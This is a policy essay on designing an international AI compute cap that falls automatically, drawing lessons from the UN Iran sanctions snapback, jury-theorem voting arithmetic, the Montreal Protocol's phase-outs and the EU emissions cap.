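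Governments have already tried a reversed default on a matter of international security. In July 2015, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The resolution suspended the earlier UN sanctions and included a "snapback" mechanism to restore them if Iran broke its commitments.

New sanctions normally need nine votes on the 15-member Council, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have blocked new sanctions on Iran. But under Resolution 2231, once a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place (UN News, 2025). A permanent member that vetoed this resolution would only have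 ensured that the sanctions returned.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in August 2025, two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft that would have continued the relief. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that South Korea put the draft forward because it held the Council's presidency that month. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations meeting summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

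A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow more time for talks. The proposal failed by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

The default decided the outcome. The Council needs nine votes to impose sanctions, so the nine opponents of relief might have imposed them under the normal procedure, but Russia and China could have vetoed that resolution. With the default reversed, the same vote brought the sanctions back.

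The threat also gave Iran and its supporters a reason to make offers, as Romer and Rosenthal's model would suggest. The three European governments had said they would agree to an extension if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes. Russia and China considered this real progress. France replied that Iran still hadn't disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and called that disclosure a minimal demand.

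So a harsh default may have produced a concession but no deal. In the budget model, the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. Here, each side may have misjudged the other, or there may have been no terms acceptable to both. The reviewers of a compute cap could fail to agree for the same reasons, and the cap would then fall past a level that most of them would have preferred.

### Russia and China refuse to accept the result

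Before the sanctions returned, Russia's ambassador told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argued that the Europeans had no right to trigger the mechanism and that all the sanctions had ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 expired. Most other Council members considered the snapback valid.

The restored sanctions came with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Both depended on further decisions made under the usual rules, and the committee works by consensus. In April 2026, China and Russia rejected the candidates for the panel and opposed a US request to update the sanctions list, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The committee also had no chair, because the dispute had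 kept the Council from allocating the leadership of its committees for the year. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that this deadlock had lasted a record eight months by August.

In September 2026, the mandate of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran came up for renewal. Eleven Security Council members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Nichols (2026) explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had existed on paper for a year without any members because the Council had to agree on appointments by consensus.

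| Date | What the Council voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continuing sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extending the deal by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails |
| 12 March 2026 | Discussing Iran under the old agenda item | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes, as vetoes don't apply to procedure |
| 17 September 2026 | Renewing the panel's mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails because of two vetoes |

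The sanctions returned unless the Council acted, so a veto could not stop them, but the panel needed the Council to extend its mandate, so a veto was enough to end it. According to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), the United Kingdom insisted afterwards that the sanctions were still binding on every country but admitted that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder.

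A VOA editorial reported that the United States has accused Russia of ignoring the sanctions outright, including by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. It is hard to tell how much the restored sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's uranium stockpile since the first strikes.

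### What a default can do when a great power rejects it

The snapback worked as a legal mechanism but largely failed to get all the major powers to act on the result. A falling compute cap would face the same difficulty if, for example, the United States or China declared a scheduled cut invalid.

Drafters can avoid some of the Security Council's problems. If the cap falls automatically but the inspectors' mandate expires every year, a government that loses the argument over the cap can end the inspections. The inspectors' mandate and funding should therefore continue until members vote to change them, and inspectors should stay in their posts until their successors arrive. New appointments shouldn't require consensus. The Iran panel had a mandate for a year but couldn't work because it had no members.

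A fixed schedule also leaves less to argue about, because a cap that falls on a set date needs no accusation. The snapback began with one, so Russia and China could claim that the accusers had broken the rules themselves or skipped a step in the dispute procedure. Members could still challenge an acceleration, or the experts' estimate of how much efficiency had improved, and a treaty with an end date would invite disputes over whether it was still in force.

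Enforcement is harder to fix. Countries that accept the sanctions on Iran can freeze its assets and refuse to sell it weapons even if Russia does not. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States might set up their own monitoring team. Several countries did this for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024. With a compute cap, the government that rejects a cut may be the one whose companies do most of the training. Others could restrict its supply of chips, but they couldn't stop it from using the ones it already had. Chips that switch to a restrictive mode when their permissions expire, as in the system Aarne and Petrie describe, would make those harder to use, but only if the government had allowed their installation and couldn't disable the mechanism.

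A great power that rejects a compromise, then, can ignore the treaty or withdraw instead of accepting the scheduled cap. This limits how much a falling cap can pressure the permissive power to compromise, and a cap that falls too far puts the pressure on the strict power instead. Suppose the permissive power in the example wants 10^24 FLOP and would rather leave than accept anything below 2 × 10^23. The first scheduled cut, to 3.3 × 10^23, gives it a reason to bargain. The second would take the cap to 1.1 × 10^23, so if the strict power wants to keep the treaty alive, it must agree to at least 2 × 10^23, twice what it wanted. A slower schedule would have given the two governments longer to negotiate before either had to consider losing the treaty.

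## Which mistakes does the one-way rule prevent, and which does it cause?

A compute cap that is too loose may let someone legally train a model that causes a catastrophe, while one that is too tight forbids models that would have been safe and useful. The one-way rule makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so defending the rule requires a reason to consider a loose cap the worse mistake.

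A cap that is too tight is also harder to detect than one that is too loose, because nobody trains the models that would have turned out to be harmless. People learn that a cap was too loose when a model trained under it proves dangerous, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

### The argument from irreversibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists, so a cap that is too loose can do permanent harm. If a cap is too tight, reviewers can raise it later, and the world loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. While they wait, reviewers may learn whether a higher cap would be safe. They should therefore keep the cap low when they are in doubt.

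Economists have a formal version of this argument. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. If development would destroy the area for good, and people may later learn how much it was worth, then leaving it alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk. This extra value is called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

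Suppose reviewers are considering a higher cap that has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 1 point a year for ten years. If not, it does permanent harm worth 60 points.

*raise the cap now = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3*

*wait a year, learn the answer, raise only if safe = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1*

*wait a year, learn nothing, raise anyway = 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 60 = 2.1*

Raising the cap now looks worthwhile, but waiting is much better if the question will be settled within the year. The quasi-option value is the 6-point difference between the last two results. Waiting is better if the chance of an answer within the year is above 15%.

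The argument depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 10 points instead of 60, raising the cap now would be worth 8 points, and waiting for a certain answer would be worth 8.1. The argument is therefore weak for someone who expects the harm from a bad outcome to be about as large as the benefits.

### Can a tight cap do permanent harm?

People who die while the cap is too low permanently lose the extra years that more advanced AI might have given them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The potential benefits include cures for all diseases and treatments that would make old people young again. Bostrom concludes that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

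In the simplest version of the calculation, someone with 40 years left to live could live for 1,400 if superintelligence went well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so by this calculation the person should accept a 97% chance of being killed. By the same reasoning, it would be right to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The calculation also gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet. Bostrom is right that delay can lead to deaths, but a cap on training delays only those cures that need larger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but each would need ten votes, so reviewers would sometimes refuse a safe one.

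Some financial losses are permanent too. The OECD's example is investment in equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A data centre built for very large training runs could still run existing models, so its owner would lose less than the owner of an idle fleet. A research team would be harder to replace once it had broken up.

The bigger problem with the rule itself is that the argument for the supermajority depends on a tight cap being easy to correct, but the supermajority makes it harder to correct.

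### What can reviewers learn by waiting?

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some facts about a technology emerge with time, such as a side effect that takes years to appear, while others emerge only when people scale it up. A falling cap allows learning by waiting but prevents much of the learning by doing.

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research would get worse if researchers could test their ideas only on models like OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, or weaker ones. This objection is weaker against a treaty that bans only training, because researchers could still study every large model from before the treaty. But they couldn't study problems that appear only in more capable models.

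Waiting also helps only if safety research makes progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, research into stronger AI and safety research. The scenario starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of losing control of AI. Suppose the company first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace while still using its spare compute for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling, the total risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

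Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. On the scenario's assumptions, halving the danger takes at least 2.9 months. Getting the final model under the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, this would take 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development.

A compute cap doesn't move any chips into safety research, so governments would have to arrange that separately. In Gan's model, training a stronger AI model is risky because nobody knows its properties yet, and running existing AI models is risky too. A pause stops the training risk, but a cap does little about the risk from running existing models, which continues month after month however low the cap falls.

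### Would a tight cap push training into secrecy?

The essay against pauses also warns that they would drive research underground and into countries with looser rules. A treaty that covered every country with many AI chips would largely address the second concern, but hidden projects are harder to rule out. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hiding 100,000 H100-equivalent chips would be difficult, but inspectors couldn't fully rule it out. Of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

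A lower cap gives more developers a reason to cheat, and they need fewer chips to exceed it. But a secret frontier project would already be breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so lowering that cap further would probably add mostly small violations, many of them no more dangerous than runs the old cap allowed. Small violations still do some damage, because inspectors have to pursue them and the most careful developers fall behind the least careful.

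Secrecy may also become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing AI but keep adding chips. If the country that is six months behind cheated at the start of the pause, it would need a year to catch up. If it cheated after two years, with far more chips, it would need less than six months, and the other country would have less time to respond. Waiting therefore adds a risk that the simple argument leaves out, although a limit on new chips, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would reduce it.

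The case for leaning towards a tight cap still holds despite these objections, at least for people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously. But if setting the cap too tight and setting it too loose can both do lasting harm, the size of the supermajority should depend on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### Fifteen reviewers who are right 70% of the time

In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote between two options can be much more reliable than a single voter if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters make their errors independently. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes a family of such results on when a group makes better decisions than one person.

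Suppose 15 reviewers must decide whether it is safe to hold the cap, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is:

*(number of ways to choose k reviewers out of 15) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k)*

The probability that at least eight reviewers are right is 95%, so a simple majority would approve an unsafe hold about 5% of the time and refuse a safe one about 5% of the time. If a hold needs ten votes, reviewers approve an unsafe one only if at least ten of them are wrong, which happens about 0.4% of the time. But they refuse a safe one whenever fewer than ten are right, which happens 28% of the time.

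| Votes needed to loosen | Wrongly loosens | Wrongly refuses | Chance that loosening is safe if exactly this many vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 13% | 93% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 0.4% | 28% | 99% |
| 12 (three quarters) | 0.01% | 70% | 99.95% |

The last column assumes that loosening was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote. Each vote against cancels one in favour, so an eight-to-seven result gives no more evidence than a single reviewer's vote. With a ten-to-five result, the margin is five votes, and the odds that loosening is safe are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1.

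A supermajority rule gives one option an advantage, and *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) argues that the rule's supporters must justify both which option gets the advantage and how large it is. The arithmetic gives a rough test of the size. A two-thirds rule does better than a simple majority if wrongly loosening the cap is more than about five times as bad as wrongly refusing to. Ten votes is the best threshold if wrongly loosening is between 13 and 69 times as bad. Someone who fears human extinction would probably put that ratio far above 69 and require more votes, while someone who worries mainly about delayed cures might put it below five.

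By the same reasoning, six votes out of 15 should be enough to accelerate if a loose cap is more than 13 times as bad as a tight one, because a 7% chance of danger remains even when the other nine reviewers see none. Few drafters would accept that threshold, and under it reviewers would order an unnecessary acceleration 28% of the time. Requiring eight votes gives up some caution to avoid rule by a minority.

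### How mistaken cuts add up

Suppose someone proposes an acceleration every year for ten years, and it is never justified. The reviewers approve it by mistake 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one mistaken acceleration is:

*1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40*

Reversing a permanent cut takes ten votes. If the reviewers looked at fresh evidence each year and their errors were independent from year to year, they would have a 72% chance of reversing the cut at the next review and a 92% chance of doing so within two reviews. A mistaken acceleration would then be in force in about one year out of 15, which is tolerable.

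Refused holds add up faster. Suppose restrictions on research stop efficiency from improving, so the right decision every year is to hold the cap. On average, the reviewers would refuse about three holds in ten years. Each refusal cuts the cap to a third, so three would leave it 27 times too low unless the reviewers later voted to restore it. If a simple majority were enough to hold the cap, they would more likely than not get all ten decisions right.

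Goodin and List suggest removing the bias by requiring the same supermajority for every option. If none gets enough votes, the question stays open. A treaty can't leave the cap undecided, but it could require ten votes for either an acceleration or a hold, and apply the scheduled cut if neither gets them. The chance of a mistaken acceleration within ten years would fall from 40% to less than 4%. But the reviewers would also refuse 28% of justified accelerations, which protect against the more serious mistake.

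More frequent votes also produce more errors. If members could propose an acceleration every month and the reviewers judged each motion afresh, the chance of at least one mistaken acceleration would reach 46% within a year. A treaty could prevent this by allowing a second motion between reviews only when there is new evidence.

### When every reviewer sees the same evidence

Real reviewers would mostly read the same test results, and if those are misleading, many reviewers will be wrong together. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair blown by the wind to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly but adds no new evidence, so as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict can only approach the chance that the evidence points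 to the truth.

If the evidence about a hold is misleading 10% of the time and each reviewer still interprets it correctly 70% of the time, Dietrich and List's formulas give very different results for the two-thirds rule.

| With ten votes needed to hold | Independent evidence | Shared evidence, misleading 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an unsafe hold | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Refuses a safe hold | 28% | 35% |
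| Chance that a hold is safe after a 10–5 vote | 99% | 89% |
| Chance that a hold is safe after a unanimous vote | Over 99.99% | 90% |

Requiring a larger supermajority hardly helps here, since a unanimous vote is only slightly more reassuring than a vote of ten to five. If governments wanted to be 95% sure that loosening was safe, no vote could make them that sure, but better evidence could. The AI system that withstood 3,000 hours of testing failed within days of a public challenge, and the earlier test results would have misled 1,000 reviewers as easily as 15.

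Misleading evidence also makes mistaken cuts last longer. The 72% chance of undoing a mistaken cut holds if reviewers see new evidence. If they see the same false alarm every year, they reach the right answer only if at least ten of them misread it, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

### Voting with the threshold in mind

Condorcet's arithmetic also assumes that reviewers vote according to their own evidence, but they may have good reason not to. When a hold needs ten votes, a reviewer's vote changes the result only if exactly nine of the other 14 support it. Suppose a reviewer's tests suggest danger, but nine colleagues think the hold is safe and five don't. The hold is still 93% likely to be safe, even counting that reviewer's result. If 93% is good enough for the reviewer, it makes sense to vote for the hold. But if everyone reasons this way, nine votes in favour no longer mean that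 nine people found evidence of safety, and the supermajority protects much less than the table shows.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this problem for juries that must be unanimous. They showed that strategic voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six people. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, but the groups' final decisions didn't fully match the theory. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds two features of real trials, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial when they can't agree.

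Discussion works best when reviewers agree on how bad each mistake is, because they can then share their evidence and vote alike. A council of governments would disagree about that, and some members would vote the same way whatever the tests showed. In the example, voting on one's own evidence makes sense only for members who consider a wrong hold between 13 and 69 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A more permissive member would always support the hold, and a more cautious one would always oppose it.

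Strategic voting could also make mistaken accelerations more common. An acceleration needs eight votes, so a reviewer's vote decides the result only when the others split seven to seven, and an even split gives no evidence either way about the danger. A strategic reviewer who thinks a cap that is too loose is three times as bad as one that is too tight would then vote to accelerate even if their own tests suggested no danger.

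### Which safeguards help?

Drafters could limit mistaken accelerations by making every acceleration expire yearly, or by having reviewers reconsider each one once and then leaving it in place. The next table compares these options over ten yearly reviews. It assumes independent reviewers, new evidence at each review, and a vote at every later review on whether to keep the cut.

| Votes needed for an accelerated cut | Mistaken cut passes and survives the next review | Justified cut fails, lapses or is reversed within ten reviews |
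|---|---|---|
| 8 to pass, 10 to undo | 1.4% | 8% |
| 8 to pass, 8 to renew every year | 0.25% | 40% |
| 8 to pass, 8 to confirm once, then 10 to undo | 0.25% | 12% |
| 10 to pass, 10 to undo | 0.1% | 30% |

Yearly expiry removes most mistaken cuts quickly but gives reviewers ten chances to drop a justified one. That brings back the 40% error rate, now for dropping justified cuts, which is the more dangerous mistake. A single mandatory confirmation does nearly as well as the best option in each column. The cut takes effect at once, and a majority has to approve a mistaken cut twice before it becomes hard to reverse.

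The second vote is useful only if the reviewers learn something after the first. If they relied on the same misleading test, they would approve the cut again 95% of the time. The treaty should therefore require a second team to repeat the tests independently before the confirmation vote.

Limiting the size of each change reduces the damage from a mistake, whatever caused it. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator overseeing a company that develops a technology. The company may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. They find that an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how much the technology can grow in each period and changes as new information arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. If the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, it is keeping the option of stopping, which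 also benefits society. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the limit later.

In their model, people can scale a technology up but never back down, so the result supports a limit on how far reviewers can raise the cap at once. It offers no similar reason to limit cuts, and a strict limit on cuts could be dangerous. If reviewers could cut the cap at most threefold beyond the schedule each year, they would need two reviews to offset a sevenfold jump in efficiency like the one from the transformer. A tenfold limit would let them offset such a jump in one review and still prevent eight members from ending nearly all legal training in a single vote.

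Reviewers could also be required to publish the reasons for their votes. If all 15 relied on the same test, outsiders would notice that the council had much less evidence than the vote count suggested. Publishing reasons would also make it harder for reviewers to vote against their own findings. Ideally, they would write down their assessments before meeting, since it is difficult to tell after a discussion who reached a conclusion independently. Some details would have to stay secret, because a report that explained exactly why a new training method justified a cut could teach others how to use the method.

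## How have automatic cuts been sped up, relaxed and repealed in practice?

No government has yet put a compute cap on a falling schedule, but several have tried automatic cuts in other fields. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, repeatedly brought their deadlines forward. The EU made its cap on greenhouse gas emissions fall faster for years, but the European Commission now wants to slow the decline. The US Congress repeatedly loosened one set of automatic cuts and repealed another before it ever applied.

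| Scheme | If nobody acts | What a change takes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production limits fall on set dates | Two thirds of members voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Faster cuts, with exemptions |
| EU emissions cap | The cap falls by a fixed amount each year | An EU law | Faster cuts, then a proposal to slow them |
| Budget Control Act | Automatic cuts lower the spending limits | An act of Congress | Congress eased the cuts for every year from 2013 to 2021 |
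| Independent Payment Advisory Board | Experts' savings take effect | A substitute with equal savings, or repeal | Congress repealed it unused |

### The ozone treaty's early one-way rule

The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer to the combined rule than any of the AI drafts. It froze the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level. The limit would then fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. Cancelling the last step required the double majority described earlier, two thirds of the members voting and two thirds of consumption. Adopting deeper cuts was slightly easier. It also required two thirds of the members voting, but they had to account for only half of total consumption, according to *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

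Two thirds of the members, together accounting for 60% of consumption, could have made the cuts deeper but could not have cancelled the step to 50%. However, this asymmetry protected only that step, and even tightening needed a supermajority.

The wording was also ambiguous, because the easier procedure covered "further adjustments and reductions", and an adjustment can raise a limit as well as lower it. A government could have argued that meeting the lower consumption test was enough to undo the cut. The specific clause on cancelling would probably have prevailed, but a compute treaty should prevent this dispute by stating which vote is needed to set a cap above the schedule.

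Members never tested the difference. In 1990 they adopted an amendment that replaced the paragraph containing it, and the separate majorities described earlier took the place of the consumption test. Under the current text, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, members must seek consensus first, and the same majority applies whether an adjustment tightens or relaxes the limits.

### From a half cut to a ban in five years

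Members rewrote the schedule for CFCs in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The next table combines the 1987 text with the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992). It leaves out small extra production allowances, mainly for supplying developing countries.

| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% of the 1986 level | 100% | 25% |
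| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The London text also committed members to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". This is a softer way to give a review a direction. Members could have left the schedule alone, but anyone who wanted to slow it down would have been arguing against the review's stated purpose.

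The London text (the 1990 column) removed the step to 80%, so for the 18 months from July 1993 it would have allowed more CFCs than the original treaty, in exchange for much deeper cuts later. Copenhagen replaced that schedule before most of the 18 months had passed. Under the combined rule, it would be unclear whether a package that loosens limits first and tightens them later needs eight votes or ten.

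The exchange made sense for the ozone layer because the damage depends largely on the total amount released over many years. A compute cap has to prevent even a single dangerous training run, and one loose year could allow one. Drafters should therefore require ten votes for any package that puts the cap above the schedule in any year, however strict the cap is afterwards.

Adjustments could move this fast because they bind every member without new ratification. Amendments take longer because each country must ratify them. In 1997 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. Even after the amendment was in force, it applied to each further country only 90 days after that country had ratified it. But adjustments work only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. A compute treaty with the same division could lower its cap quickly, while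 extending the cap to a new activity, such as the compute that models use when answering, would have to wait for ratification.

### Later adjustments went both ways

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. At the 1995 meeting, members agreed to end most use of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2010 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). They later moved the date for developed countries to 2005.

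In 2007 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* set a schedule for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs. Developed countries had to cut HCFCs by 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, and complete the phase-out in 2020. Developing countries had to freeze HCFCs in 2013, cut them by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and complete the phase-out in 2030. Both groups kept a small allowance for servicing old equipment for ten years after their final date. The decision also promised developing countries enough money to cover the agreed extra costs.

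The most recent adjustment loosened the rules. In 2018 the treaty's technical panel reported that a few users would still need HCFCs after 2020. Members then widened the servicing allowance to cover fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and a medical spray for burns, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. They also allowed themselves to approve further essential uses. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, they asked the panel to report again in 2023 and 2027 on whether these users had found alternatives.

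Members have used the adjustment procedure to loosen requirements, but sparingly, for named uses, after a technical report, and more than a decade after setting the deadline.

### A voting rule that nobody needed

The two-thirds majority rule has probably mattered much less than its place in the treaty suggests. In July 2026, when two countries were competing for one committee seat, an official warned delegates that they might have to vote. The Ozone Secretariat reported that it would be the first time in the treaty's 40 years that members had failed to reach consensus. Every acceleration of the cuts had therefore passed without a vote.

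The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but the big producers often wanted the cuts anyway. The 1992 trade report *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* said the new dates brought the treaty into line with plans the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year.

Money also helped. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, to help developing countries comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Protocol is good evidence that governments can keep adjusting a schedule for decades, but it is almost no evidence of what happens when eight of 15 members impose a faster cut on the other seven.

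### Two exemptions for the same chemical

A limit can loosen while its official deadline stays the same, as happened with methyl bromide. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most uses in 2005, but the treaty let members approve "critical uses" that had no workable alternative. Countries asked for 18,700 tonnes for 2005 in more than 140 applications, and members approved about 16,050 tonnes, or 86% (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, 2024).

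| Year of use | Critical-use exemptions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 5,255 |
| 2012 | 1,261 |
| 2015, including developing countries | 745 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

The United States received about 60% of the first year's total. Its companies had reported holding 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's exemption of 9,553 tonnes for 2005. Members were supposed to allow new production only when stocks were insufficient. The panel acknowledges that companies own these stocks and might not make them available, but given these figures, the early exemptions seem to have been generous.

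Applicants had to reapply every year. A committee of experts checked whether each applicant had shown that alternatives were technically or economically unworkable, and could recommend a smaller amount or none. Governments then decided. Countries with exemptions also had to submit plans for ending the use and report their stocks.

The last exemption went to Canada, for a strawberry-plant nursery on Prince Edward Island. Growers elsewhere had switched to other treatments, but worries about groundwater kept the main chemical alternatives off the island. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, members approved 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. Canada's pesticide regulator then cancelled this use of methyl bromide on soil, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). Over their two decades, the exemptions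 had shrunk by more than 99.9%.

A separate exemption, with no end date and no yearly approval, covers quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, in which exporters and inspectors fumigate goods to keep pests from crossing borders. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2025) told members that use under this exemption rose by about 2,000 tonnes in 2024, or 25%, to around 10,000 tonnes. The panel says alternatives exist for these uses. It also planned to discuss whether some treatment of soil before planting belongs under quarantine, since countries that classify it that way don't have to apply for a critical-use exemption.

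The exemption that expired every year almost disappeared, while the permanent one was still growing twenty years later. Expiry may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of users differ and importing countries may insist on methyl bromide even where something else would work. If a compute treaty permanently exempted medical research, developers would have a lasting reason to describe their training runs as medical. An exemption for one named run, with its own limit in FLOP and an expiry date, would be much harder to extend to other work.

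The rules for halons, which put out fires, were stricter at first. The treaty banned most production in developed countries from 1994 but allowed exceptions for essential uses. In 1993 and 1994 the experts rejected every application because users could draw on existing stocks, according to an Ozone Secretariat presentation (2026). Airlines still need halons, and members may now have to consider changing the application process. Under a compute treaty that bans only training, people could similarly keep using models trained under earlier caps. This would soften the first few cuts and reduce demand for exemptions, though not for companies that entered the field late.

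### How much did substitutes matter?

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that companies found cheap replacements for CFCs. The Copenhagen dates support this explanation, since the United States and Europe had decided they could meet those dates before the treaty required them to.

Methyl bromide is a harder case for automatic cuts. The US Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective substitutes for all uses of methyl bromide in the near term. Farmers expected to switch to treatments that cost more and worked less well. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that developed countries had won their first exemptions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed.

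So the lack of good substitutes delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide but did not prevent it. The deadline probably created much of the demand for alternatives, and having to apply each year to keep using methyl bromide put pressure on anyone who hadn't adopted them. Cheap substitutes are a better explanation for how quickly members could act than for whether they acted at all.

Substitution made the ozone treaty work, but it would gradually weaken a compute cap. A farmer who replaces methyl bromide with steam still gets healthy strawberries and does less damage to the ozone layer, but a developer who replaces compute with better training methods gets an equally capable model with the same dangers. The helpful substitutes would be products that don't need a more capable general model, such as narrow systems for medical diagnosis.

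Ozone-depleting chemicals are also easier to check from outside than secret training runs, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air, where a training run leaves nothing to measure. Measurements of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, don't match what countries report, and members asked for more analysis in November 2026.

### The EU emissions cap

The EU's Emissions Trading System caps total greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, factories and other large sources. Companies need an allowance for each tonne they emit and can trade allowances, and the supply falls every year without a new decision. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the cap fell by 1.7% a year until 2020 and by 2.2% a year from 2021. The rate rose to 4.3% in 2024 and is due to reach 4.4% in 2028.

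These percentages refer to a fixed starting quantity, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year and each cut removes a larger share of what is left. A cut of 4.4 points removes a tenth of the remaining allowances when the cap is at 44% of the starting quantity, and half of them when it is at 8.8%. Under existing law, the emissions cap would reach zero around 2040, whereas a compute cap that falls by division never reaches zero.

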